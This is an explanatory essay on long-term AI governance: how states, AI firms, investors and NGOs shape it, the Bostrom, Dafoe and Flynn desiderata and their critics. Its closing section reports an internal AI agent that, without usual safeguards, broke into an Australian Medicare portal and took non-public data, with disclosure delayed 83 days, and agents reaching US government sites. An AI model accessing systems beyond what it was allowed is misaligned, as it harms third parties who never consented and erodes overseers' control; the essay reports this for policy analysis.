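# States, AI firms, investors and NGOs in the long-term governance of AI, and the principles they can share

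## The actors and what long-term AI governance means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Long-term AI governance consists of the public and private norms, rules and institutions that shape how superintelligence develops and what effects it has. Some of this governance already exists, because choices about today's models affect who will be able to build their successors, and under what constraints.

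Four kinds of actor do much to shape long-term AI governance. States pass laws, spend public money and negotiate with each other. AI firms develop the most capable AI models. The chip makers that sell them processors and the cloud providers that rent them computing power are separate businesses with their own interests. Investors, including venture funds, sovereign funds, pension funds and corporate partners, supply capital to AI firms. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are independent of government and do not seek profit. In AI they include research institutes, campaign groups and evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

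The grouping of states, AI firms, investors and NGOs comes from a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the policy researcher Carrick Flynn. In 2016 they argued that one set of policy principles for superintelligence is relevant to all four groups, despite the groups' different values and interests. The substance of this claim depends on what "superintelligence", "governance" and the names of the actors cover, and none of these terms has a precise boundary.

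### How far above human, and how far ahead

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers general AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and brings revolutionary advances across many sectors, much faster than civilisation changes now. In this scenario, cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and early superintelligent systems might quickly design better ones.

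Others define superintelligence more exactly, but with different thresholds. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, an announcement from the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that campaigns on AI risk, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a much higher threshold. A superintelligent system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as only about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks.

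The gap between these definitions has practical consequences. A system that outdid every individual person at most tasks, but not a whole research field, would fall under the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants but would not yet count as superintelligence at Google DeepMind. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It also gives an example of the problems a poorly chosen definition can cause. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials revised the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective.

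"Long-term" is ambiguous too. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), distinguish issues that will arise far in the future from issues whose consequences will last a long time. People who worried about superintelligence once meant both, because they expected it to be distant and its effects to be permanent. If it may be only a few years away, only the second meaning still applies. A rule about who may control such a system might be needed next year and still bind people a century later.

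### Why private rules count as governance

Bostrom and colleagues use "governance" to cover the norms and arrangements that arise from AI firms, investors and NGOs, as well as the acts of states. They take the idea from political science. The *Handbook of transnational governance*, edited by Thomas Hale and David Held, treats corporate codes of conduct and partnerships between NGOs, governments and companies as parts of world politics, alongside treaties and diplomacy. Abbott and Snidal explain in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* that NGOs and firms began to write standards themselves because treaties and intergovernmental organisations had failed to regulate international business adequately.

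An account of AI governance needs to cover firms, investors and NGOs as well as states, because much happens inside a firm before any official sees it. Suppose a firm forbids its staff to release a model until it passes certain safety tests. For everyone outside the firm, that rule works roughly like a product regulation, though no legislature voted on it. An investor who makes funding conditional on the tests adds a second constraint. An NGO that designs the tests helps decide what "safe" means in practice. Someone who looked only at statutes would miss all of this, and would not notice if a firm quietly dropped its rule.

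Public and private bodies acted in parallel on cryptography in December 2026. *AI #197*, a weekly commentary (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a joint statement by eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, that urges a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. US security agencies also issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The companies' statement has no legal force, but it could change what thousands of other businesses do, partly because the signatories run so much of the world's software.

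Calling every arrangement that shapes outcomes "governance" may lend an air of authority to what is only power. A distinction in Dafoe's later work, *AI Governance*, answers this fair objection. Dafoe uses the term descriptively for the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and normatively for the hope that these will promote decisions that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. A reckless release policy is governance in the descriptive sense and bad governance in the normative one. Counting a firm's norms as governance therefore means that they have effects, and leaves open whether the firm has any right to set them. It also doesn't imply that all norms are equally firm. Abbott and Snidal note that the private institutions they study work mainly through voluntary standards, and a company can usually abandon a voluntary standard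 more easily than a government can repeal a law.

The term "policy" is similarly broad. Bostrom and colleagues use "policy proposals" to mean both official documents and the plans of private actors, such as corporations, research funders and non-profit research centres.

### From working paper to book chapter

*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) first appeared as a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. A desideratum is a property that a good policy or governance arrangement should have, other things equal. Bostrom and colleagues wrote in the abstract that their desiderata mattered to many actors, "including states, AI technology firms, investors, and NGOs".

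They rewrote much of the text in 2018 and added the phrase "vector field" to the title. The phrase refers to a set of shifts that special circumstances should make in every actor's policy, wherever that policy starts. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, which compares the versions, the 2016 text contains only a light allusion to this idea. The comparison also lists two other changes: the heading "Mode" became "Process", and three fuller desiderata replaced "Responsibility and wisdom". Oxford University Press then published the paper as a chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher S. Matthew Liao. Symons (2025), in *Review Essay*, dates the book's online edition to 22 October 2020.

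*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* no longer names the four actors in its abstract, which refers only to "a wide range of actors". The body of the paper still names them when it explains what governance means, but it adds "other relevant actors", and another passage mentions political parties and individuals. The list was therefore never presented as complete. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI governance* adds hardware suppliers, academia, standard-setting bodies, international organisations, the media and the public, but its summary has no separate entry for investors. The shorter list has gaps, but it does include the investors who fund AI.

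### Late 2026: a speculative question becomes practical

In the 2018 text, Bostrom and colleagues still called superintelligence a speculative prospect and asked readers to treat its arrival this century as an assumption. Machine-learning researchers in the surveys they cited thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2050 or 2060. Eight years later, in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Dafoe, describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. AI has already produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing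 power grows tenfold each year, rounded down from 11.25, the product of yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times). In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. It may take much longer, and Genewein and colleagues leave open that progress could stall near human level. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that well-considered international norms and institutions usually take years or decades to put in place. If superintelligence could arrive sooner than that, work on governing it has to begin before anyone knows when it will arrive.

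### Five hard cases

Real organisations can be hard to sort into the four categories. Abbott and Snidal faced a similar problem with international business standards, and placed each institution on a "Governance Triangle" according to the roles that different actors play in it. The triangle has corners for states, firms and NGOs, but not for investors. The same approach works for AI if a fourth role is added for investors. An organisation's role in a particular decision then depends on whether it uses public authority, control over a model, capital, or evidence and persuasion.

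A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's money, so by ownership it is part of the state. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of listed companies and votes its shares much like a large pension fund, so for most purposes it is an investor. Another fund might buy a large stake in a single AI firm on condition that the firm builds data centres in the fund's home country. That fund would be investing to pursue the state's goals, so calling it only an investor or only a state actor would be misleading.

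State AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government bodies, but their daily work of testing models and publishing findings resembles that of an NGO evaluator. An institute with no legal power to demand access to a model has to ask the firm for it, as an NGO would. Unlike an NGO, an institute answers to the government, and its findings can go straight to ministers and security agencies. But those ministers may also be courting the firm whose model has just done badly.

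OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a commercial company under the nonprofit's control. The company is an AI firm regardless of its parent's charter, because it trains and sells models. The nonprofit is harder to classify. It does not seek profit, but it lacks the independence from the firm that makes an outside evaluator or campaign group useful. Its influence comes from controlling the company, which puts it closer to an owner's position than to a critic's.

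Chip makers fall outside the four categories until they start to invest. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, has bought shares in AI firms that use its products. A chip maker with such shares gains through both their value and its own sales when an AI firm expands. If development were slowed for safety, an ordinary shareholder such as a pension fund might accept later returns in exchange for a lower risk of disaster, but the chip maker would lose orders straight away.

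The last case is a charity funded by gifts from AI firms' staff. It is legally an NGO, but if the donors give shares, or promise to give once they can sell them, its budget rises and falls with the firms' value. It then has something like an investor's interest, without an investor's vote. That is a reason to check where the charity's money comes from before treating its praise of a firm as an outsider's opinion, though it does not prove that the charity will be lenient with the firms. Some of the donors may have given precisely because the firms worry them.

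The four categories describe roles, and one organisation can play several. When an investor and a chip maker back the same policy, their agreement is weaker evidence of common ground if they are the same company. An organisation should also carry the duties of every role it plays, because courts and voters hold organisations to account, not roles. Otherwise a sovereign fund could answer questions about human rights by calling itself merely an investor, and questions about its returns by pointing to national policy.

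### Stake, responsibility, leverage and legitimacy

Four more terms describe an actor's relation to a decision. A stake is what an actor could gain or lose from how advanced AI turns out, or what it cares about morally in that outcome. Responsibility is what an actor ought to do and can rightly be blamed for not doing. Leverage is an actor's ability to change what other actors do. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from the power to make them.

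A stake in a decision, responsibility for it, leverage over it and the right to make it often belong to different actors. For example, an AI firm might plan to release a model that, according to its own tests, could help someone start an epidemic. A farmer on another continent has a stake in the release because she could die in that epidemic, but she has no say in it and no duty to prevent it. The firm is responsible, since it built the model and knows the test results. The cloud provider that would run the model has leverage because it could refuse, but its contract to supply computing power does not entitle it to decide how much risk of an epidemic the public should bear. The legislature of the firm's home country has a better claim to decide that, at least for its own citizens, but the farmer did not elect it, and it may not learn of the tests until the model is out.

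## The argument that the same principles can guide different actors

The firm, the cloud provider, the legislature and the farmer would probably disagree about how much danger a useful model may bring. To handle such disagreements, Bostrom and colleagues try to stay "somewhat neutral" between common ideologies and private interests, and ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change an actor's existing policy, whatever it is. They do not take either of the two familiar approaches, which are to argue that one moral or political standard is correct and work out what it demands, or to assume several standards in turn and see what follows from each.

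### The premises

Their argument concerns the weight that an actor gives to a goal, such as economic equality or the prevention of catastrophe. It runs as follows:

1. Actors begin with different weights. Call an actor's present weight X.
2. Superintelligence would bring special circumstances, Y, that are absent or much weaker today.
3. Under Y, each actor should by its own standards give the goal a new weight, f_Y(X).
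4. The function f follows a simple pattern across many starting points.
5. So actors who disagree about values can still agree on the direction in which policy should move.

Actors can follow the same directional principle without adopting new values. Suppose one family spends a little on fire insurance and another spends a lot, and both move to a dry forest. Each now has reason to spend more, and neither has to accept the other's attitude to risk. A directional principle is the same kind of claim about policy. In mathematics, a "vector field" attaches an arrow to every point, as a weather chart does for wind. Here each point is a moral or political position, and the arrow shows which way someone who holds it should move.

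Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with economic equality. The function might add the same amount to everyone's emphasis on equality. Or some kinds of inequality could stop mattering while others came to matter more, so that people of every persuasion would have to think about equality differently. Bostrom and colleagues offer the vector field "metaphorically or qualitatively" and do not quantify it.

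### Four actors and one formula

In an invented example, a state gives 20% of its AI effort to preventing catastrophe, an AI firm 10%, an investor 5% and an NGO 60%. Suppose that f(X) = X + 0.25(1 − X), so that each actor moves a quarter of its other effort to preventing catastrophe. The state gives 80% to other work, and a quarter of that is 20 points, so its share for preventing catastrophe rises to 40%.

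| Actor | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| AI firm | 10% | 32.5% | +22.5 |
| Investor | 5% | 28.75% | +23.75 |
| NGO | 60% | 70% | +10 |

All four actors give catastrophe more weight, but they still disagree about how much it should get. The gap between the NGO and the investor shrinks from 55 points to 41.25, and the ranking stays the same. The formula also relies on a strong assumption, since an actor that gave catastrophe no weight would go straight to 25%. A rule that doubled every weight would leave that actor at zero. It would also require a larger increase from the state than from the investor, whereas the first rule requires a slightly smaller one, and it would raise the NGO to an impossible 120%. Two people could therefore agree that every actor should do more and still disagree about which should change most.

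The method fails if f is only what Bostrom and colleagues call a "lookup table". If superintelligence gave the state reason to go from 20% to 35%, the firm to drop from 10% to 4%, the investor to stay the same and the NGO to fall to 50%, the results could be listed, but no rule would connect them or show what a fifth actor should do. The single set of principles for all four would then be four separate sets. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and say that analysis would have to go back to defending one standard or exploring several separately.

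For the actors to agree on direction, the change must have the same sign for all of them, which is a stronger condition than f having a simple pattern. If f were a rule that every actor below 30% should do more and every actor above 30% should do less, it would be simple but would still push the NGO in the opposite direction from the rest.

### What the universalizability test excludes

Actors can share a direction that nobody should want. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that special circumstances give actor A a stronger reason than usual to harm actor B, and B a stronger reason to harm A. One could generalize this into advice to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", but no one would welcome a world in which everyone took that advice. Bostrom and colleagues therefore limit their list to shifts that pass a basic universalizability test, meaning that the shift must remain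 desirable when everybody makes it.

The test matters in AI because a race can produce this sort of pattern. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a competition to build artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would hit every player. The same loss appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy now or wait, and the size of the disaster deters nobody. "Deploy before your rival does" would be a common direction for all the racers, but it fails the test because each would prefer that they all held back.

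However, excluding a shift from a list of principles doesn't remove anyone's reason to make it. The desiderata describe what actors would want everyone to do. A firm deciding what to do alone, while its rivals carry on as before, may reach a different answer. The test is also fairly weak, because the footnote's example is a change that nobody would want. This leaves open how to treat a change that most actors would welcome but that would harm a few.

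### Twelve desiderata and the circumstances behind them

Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve desiderata from features of a transition to superintelligence that are either unique to it or likely to be unusually strong.

| Heading | Desideratum | Circumstance behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Superintelligence could raise wealth, health and lifespan much further and faster than ordinary technology |
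| Efficiency | AI safety | The chance that AI destroys humanity may not be very small |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation | New weapons or reckless competition could make a failure of global coordination catastrophic |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Change may outrun agreements, laws and institutions |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it |
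| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Vast wealth could satisfy many modest values at trivial cost |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power could become far more concentrated, or change hands abruptly |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Digital minds might be able to suffer, unseen and in huge numbers |
| Population | Population policy | Digital minds could copy themselves very quickly |
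| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decisions will be unfamiliar, deep and highly technical |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Events may move faster than treaties |
| Process | Adaptability | AI could undermine norms such as consent and political participation |

Conditional stabilisation applies only if drastic measures are the sole way to avert a catastrophe, in which case some actor should be able to suppress dangerous knowledge, impose intensive global surveillance or establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Population policy must address votes as well as living standards. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies. Adaptability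 covers cases such as a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Consent would then no longer be evidence that a deal was fair, and people might need their own AI adviser before their agreement counted.

Epsilon-magnanimity is the best example of the method. Mathematicians use the Greek letter epsilon for a very small quantity, and the idea is that a tiny share of enormous wealth could satisfy many values that now go unmet only because of cost. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year each would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach roughly $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. They also describe a planner who cares mainly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. She permits factory farming in a poor society but discourages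 it in one rich enough that even her slight concern for animals justifies the cost.

How much the planner cares almost stops mattering, as long as they care at all. People who began far apart end up supporting the same policy, which goes well beyond agreeing on a direction. But this holds only for goals that money can satisfy and that few people oppose for reasons other than cost. Making everyone richer doesn't resolve a dispute over who should command an army of AI systems, for example.

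*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* suggests that the technical details of AI matter most for the efficiency and population desiderata, and that the allocation and process desiderata would apply to any technological revolution, including the agricultural and industrial ones. If so, the allocation and process desiderata are less specific to AI than the argument implies. They may also be more reliable, because they would hold even if forecasts about AI turned out wrong.

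### Disagreement about the circumstances

The same notes summarize the argument as the claim that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that the argument needs something stronger, "a shared way in which facts matter". Someone who cares mostly about material consumption and someone who cares mostly about dignity and relationships may both accept every forecast about automation and still draw only loosely related lessons. The commenter is right about the logic, because if the same facts matter to different people in unrelated ways, f becomes a lookup table again.

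The argument also treats Y as common ground, but there is evidence that people disagree most about Y. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI. They used several language models to break each argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and value judgements, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions. Of the root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on another disagreement, 40.1% were about causal beliefs, 25.7% about forecasts and only 11.1% about value judgements, although value judgements made up 16.6% of the premises. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether superintelligence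 will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from its failures.

If differences in values cause little of the conflict over AI policy, a method for working around them removes only a minor obstacle. LeCun and Yampolskiy could start from the same values and reach very different policies because they expect AI to develop differently. Bostrom and colleagues assume their scenario without arguing for it, and invite readers who give it some positive probability to treat the paper as the start of a conversation. This is a better reply to doubters than it may seem, because even a low probability of superintelligence can shift policy. For example, a state might devote 20% of its effort to preventing catastrophe in an ordinary world and 40% if superintelligence were coming. If it puts the chance of superintelligence at one in ten, a simple average gives 22%. Doubt makes the shift smaller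 but doesn't reverse it, unless the doubter thinks that some opposite danger, such as technological stagnation, is just as likely.

Podcast guests are an imperfect guide to states, firms and investors because they speak mostly for themselves. They also leave many of their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements in the study. Koçak and colleagues also make no claim about why anyone holds a view. A firm that would lose billions from a delay has a motive to forecast that the risks are small, so an apparent dispute about facts could be a conflict of interest.

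The choice of which circumstances to list can also reflect values. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an NGO, describes a future in which misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity, and calls for strict international control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes a future of growth and abundance, threatened mainly by stagnation and regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a research group known for criticising the AI industry, focuses on marginalised communities and defends the right to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. One text per camp is a small sample, but it illustrates the problem. If each camp listed the circumstances itself and then asked which way policy should move, each would reach a different answer, and each could say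 in good faith that it was only following the circumstances.

Bostrom and colleagues draw on more than one of these pictures, since they list both extinction and abundance. They also say that their list is incomplete and that a strong proposal would have to include considerations specific to particular moral views. This allows for individual omissions but doesn't show that the list is balanced, because an incomplete list can lean to one side. For example, they begin from the aim of achieving "humanity's potential for desirable development", and they count the settlement of space among the opportunities that humanity should not squander. Someone who thinks that a good society should sometimes choose not to build what it could would have started from a different aim.

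### Fast progress against safety

According to Bostrom and colleagues, a strong proposal would satisfy every desideratum to a high degree. But some desiderata conflict. Conditional stabilisation may require global surveillance or a single supreme authority, while continuity weighs against concentrated power, and Bostrom and colleagues include automated surveillance among the things that could concentrate it. Expeditious progress and AI safety conflict more directly, because additional safety work may take time, and people who could have benefited from superintelligence will die while they wait.

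In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long it is worth waiting before launching superintelligence. In the simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, but could expect 1,400 with superintelligence because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Later versions of the model allow safety to improve with time, discount the future and give less value to each extra year of a long life. In many of these, the best delay is months or a few years.

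This paper uses a method that Bostrom and colleagues had earlier set aside. It assumes one standard, on which only the interests of existing people count, and derives the consequences. It also gives reasons to doubt that f has a common direction on speed. Bostrom writes that the best timing "is not the same for everyone". People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so other things equal they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Impatience can also favour either delay or haste. If life after superintelligence would be longer but no better, a higher discount rate favours delay, since the distant extra years count for less. If that life would also be much better, a higher discount rate favours haste, since waiting postpones the improvement. Two equally impatient actors could therefore move in opposite directions.

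Bostrom and colleagues had partly anticipated this in the earlier paper. They divided expeditious progress into two goals, reaching humanity's full potential eventually and reaching it soon enough to benefit people now alive, and said that the balance between them would depend on an actor's values. So actors never all shared the aim of going faster. They might all want progress that is safe and not needlessly slow, but they could still disagree about how long any delay should be.

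Bostrom argues that researchers would learn about safety fastest once they had the finished system to study, perhaps during its first weeks or months. In many of the model's scenarios, the best course is therefore to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. This could ease the conflict by giving the advocates of speed and of caution each part of what they want. But it depends on someone being able and willing to pause when the temptation to launch is greatest, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

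In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole exercise. He criticises its exclusive focus on people alive today, which leaves out future generations. He also argues that most people's preferences go well beyond their own well-being, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom does state the restriction to existing people plainly and leaves other standards for later work, so the objection is stronger against using his results to guide policy than against the calculations. It also shows why one might prefer a vector field. Anyone who rejects a single standard can ignore the precise answers it gives, while the directional method is relevant to people with a wider range of standards but can't be used to work out how many years to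 wait.

### Continuity and those who already have power

Bostrom and colleagues use continuity to mean that two kinds of change should not be "unnecessarily large". One is concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal. The other is permutation, in which people swap places so that present rank no longer predicts future rank. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* instead takes continuity to mean policies that help sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power. If that were right, the desideratum would suit a rich state or a large investor far better than someone with little to lose.

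The objection applies mainly to permutation. Suppose one person has 91 coins and nine others have one coin each. All ten put their names in an urn, and each draws a name and takes over that person's holdings. Before the draw, each person can expect 10 coins. The rich person therefore expects to lose 81 coins, while the other nine can't end up with less than the one coin they started with. If the swap caused no disorder, those nine would have no selfish reason to prefer continuity.

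Bostrom and colleagues make the same observation in a footnote. They answer that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds usually want less inequality, and would take little satisfaction in a few of the poor changing places with the rich. They also say the desideratum applies only to the extent that an actor dislikes such shifts, whether on principle or because it expects to lose. Both points are fair, but the condition weakens the claim that the desideratum is universal. Their argument gives an ambitious outsider who hopes for a reshuffle no reason to want continuity, except that the disorder might be bad for everyone.

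The other half of the continuity desideratum restrains the powerful. An AI firm that expects to reach superintelligence first has the most to gain from concentration, but under continuity it should accept less. Universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity would also guarantee something to the people who have least. An actor that cited continuity to defend its own position but ignored the other desiderata would be misusing the argument.

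### How much a shared direction settles

In the invented example, suppose a proposed rule requires every actor to give at least 30% of its AI effort to preventing catastrophe. Before the shift, only the NGO meets that standard. Afterwards the state and the firm meet it too, at 40% and 32.5%, and only the investor falls short. If the proposed minimum is 50%, only the NGO meets it, both before and after the shift. Agreement on direction can therefore create a majority for a modest rule without creating one for a demanding rule. It is most useful when a proposal lies between what actors do now and what their own values would lead them to do.

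Each actor's starting point is also hard to establish. Bostrom and colleagues define it as the policy the actor would prefer outside the special circumstances, but by late 2026 many AI firms have already changed their plans because they expect superintelligence. A firm at 32.5% might say that it has already made the shift and need do nothing more. A critic who took 32.5% as the starting point and applied the formula again would demand about 49%. Both apply the same principle but disagree about the firm's starting point, which is hypothetical and cannot be observed.

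All twelve desiderata are supposed to receive extra weight, but if weights are shares of a fixed budget or of a minister's attention, they can't all rise unless something else falls. When two desiderata compete, as speed and safety do, each actor has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and it will do so using the values that the method was meant to leave aside. Bostrom and colleagues present the twelve as criteria for judging proposals, without ranking them, and say that further research is needed to work out the proposals and fit them to each actor.

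In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers their approach the closest to the paper's own but incomplete, because it gives no necessary conditions and does not classify failures. Meeting a desideratum only counts in a proposal's favour, whereas a proposal that fails a necessary condition is unacceptable however well it does elsewhere. For example, a plan to let a superintelligent system settle disputes between states might do very well on speed and conditional stabilisation, but the list of twelve desiderata does not specify at what point its other faults should rule it out.

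Rost proposes six conditions that an adequate arrangement must all meet: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of humans to correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on the system's scope, and resilience if it fails. Rost applies them to a system that is far more capable than humans and has a limited, constitutionally defined role in government, and finds deep failures on four. Better institutions might repair two of these failures by keeping the system's role from expanding and by avoiding dependence on a single machine. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens could not assess reasons that no human mind can follow or effectively contest the decisions of a system so much more capable than they are.

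These conditions are firm, but they derive largely from democratic and republican thought, and Rost raises the objection that any superhuman governor would fail such tests by construction. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. For example, central banks largely pass the accountability test, while a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails the legitimacy test. The tests can therefore distinguish between institutions, but they aren't neutral, and Rost prefers to state the commitments behind them openly. Rost also asks a narrower question, whether to put a machine in office, while most decisions about superintelligence in the coming years will be about what humans may build. Still, an actor that wants to be able to reject a proposal outright will need some minimum standards of this kind, and will have to defend them to people who do not share its values.

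## Why each actor has reason to care about the long term

Shared principles are of little use unless each actor has a reason to follow them. That reason comes from the actor's stake in the outcome, which can be self-interested or moral. A pension fund might oppose the reckless release of an AI model because a market crash would cut its members' pensions, or because strangers might die.

Many people's exposure to harm from AI is also far out of proportion to their share of the gains. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI firms as capturing large private gains while much of the social cost falls on other people and organisations. The founder of an AI firm and a shopkeeper in Peru would both die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but only the founder would become a billionaire if all went well. Even if both were purely selfish and agreed on the odds, the founder would accept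 risks that the shopkeeper would refuse.

### Risk without consent

A risk externality is a risk that one party's activity imposes on others who did not agree to it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might destroy humanity, she bears part of the risk when someone builds it. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

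Courts usually handle harm afterwards, by making whoever caused it pay. That fails when the victim is dead or the damage exceeds what the responsible party owns. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider compensating people for the probability of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. For example, if a court would award $5m for a death, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death would call for $5,000. They caution that innovators also benefit people who never pay them, so charging innovators for the risks without rewarding these benefits could produce worse incentives than doing neither.

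This argument persuades only actors who care about fairness, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. A firm that cares only about profit loses nothing by ignoring the girl, because she is in no position to sue it or boycott its products. Future generations are in an even weaker position. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that they cannot penalise companies, and expects AI firms to spend too little on preventing harm to them. Compensation also does not amount to consent. If the girl would have refused the risk at any price, giving her a share of the wealth does not settle whether anyone had the right to impose that risk on her.

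### Not knowing who will win

A second argument can persuade selfish actors too. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. Bostrom and colleagues think a partial veil exists for superintelligence, since nobody is sure who will build it, when or where. They also think most actors value additional wealth and power less once they have some. Most people, they suggest, would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though both options give control of one life on average.

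The same reasoning favours an agreement to share the gains. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, and each values wealth by its square root. The average payoff is 100, but each country values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 10, because a tenth of √1,000 equals √10. A binding agreement to split the prize equally would guarantee each country 100, which is much better for it even if it cares only about itself.

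By late 2026 a few firms and countries are well ahead, so there is less uncertainty about who will win. Suppose one country has a 60% chance of winning and the other nine have about 4.4% each. The favourite would value its chance as much as a guaranteed 360, so it would reject an equal split. It should still accept a guaranteed 400, which would leave about 67 for each of the others, who value their chances at only about 2 each. The argument therefore still holds when the odds are unequal, but it supports a division that favours the leaders.

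This argument has less force for an actor that does not mind gambling. A venture fund is used to long odds, because it expects most of its investments to fail and relies on a few enormous successes. A ruler who wants to dominate others may value the tenth unit of power as much as the first. Whichever actor wins also has a motive to break the agreement afterwards, so the others need a way to bind that actor beforehand.

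### States with and without AI firms

States have their security, revenue and survival at stake. A state that hosts leading AI firms can tax them and use their models for defence. It also has reason to fear both a rival's superintelligence and one that nobody controls, so the same minister may see reasons for both speed and caution. A state without such firms collects less revenue from them and has little say over how they build their models, but a failure can still harm people in its territory.

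In June 2026, OpenAI was using an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent was internal and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had no evidence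 that the agent had accessed patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is near. But it is a clear case of a risk externality, since nobody in Australia knew about the experiment and so the country could neither agree to it nor stop it. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences. This offer resembles compensation, but it came after the event and on terms OpenAI proposed.

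A state that hosts AI firms is still exposed to their mistakes. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the US government could bring the heads of the largest firms to the White House within days, where they signed a voluntary commitment on internal controls. Görgen objects that the rest of the world had no place at such meetings.

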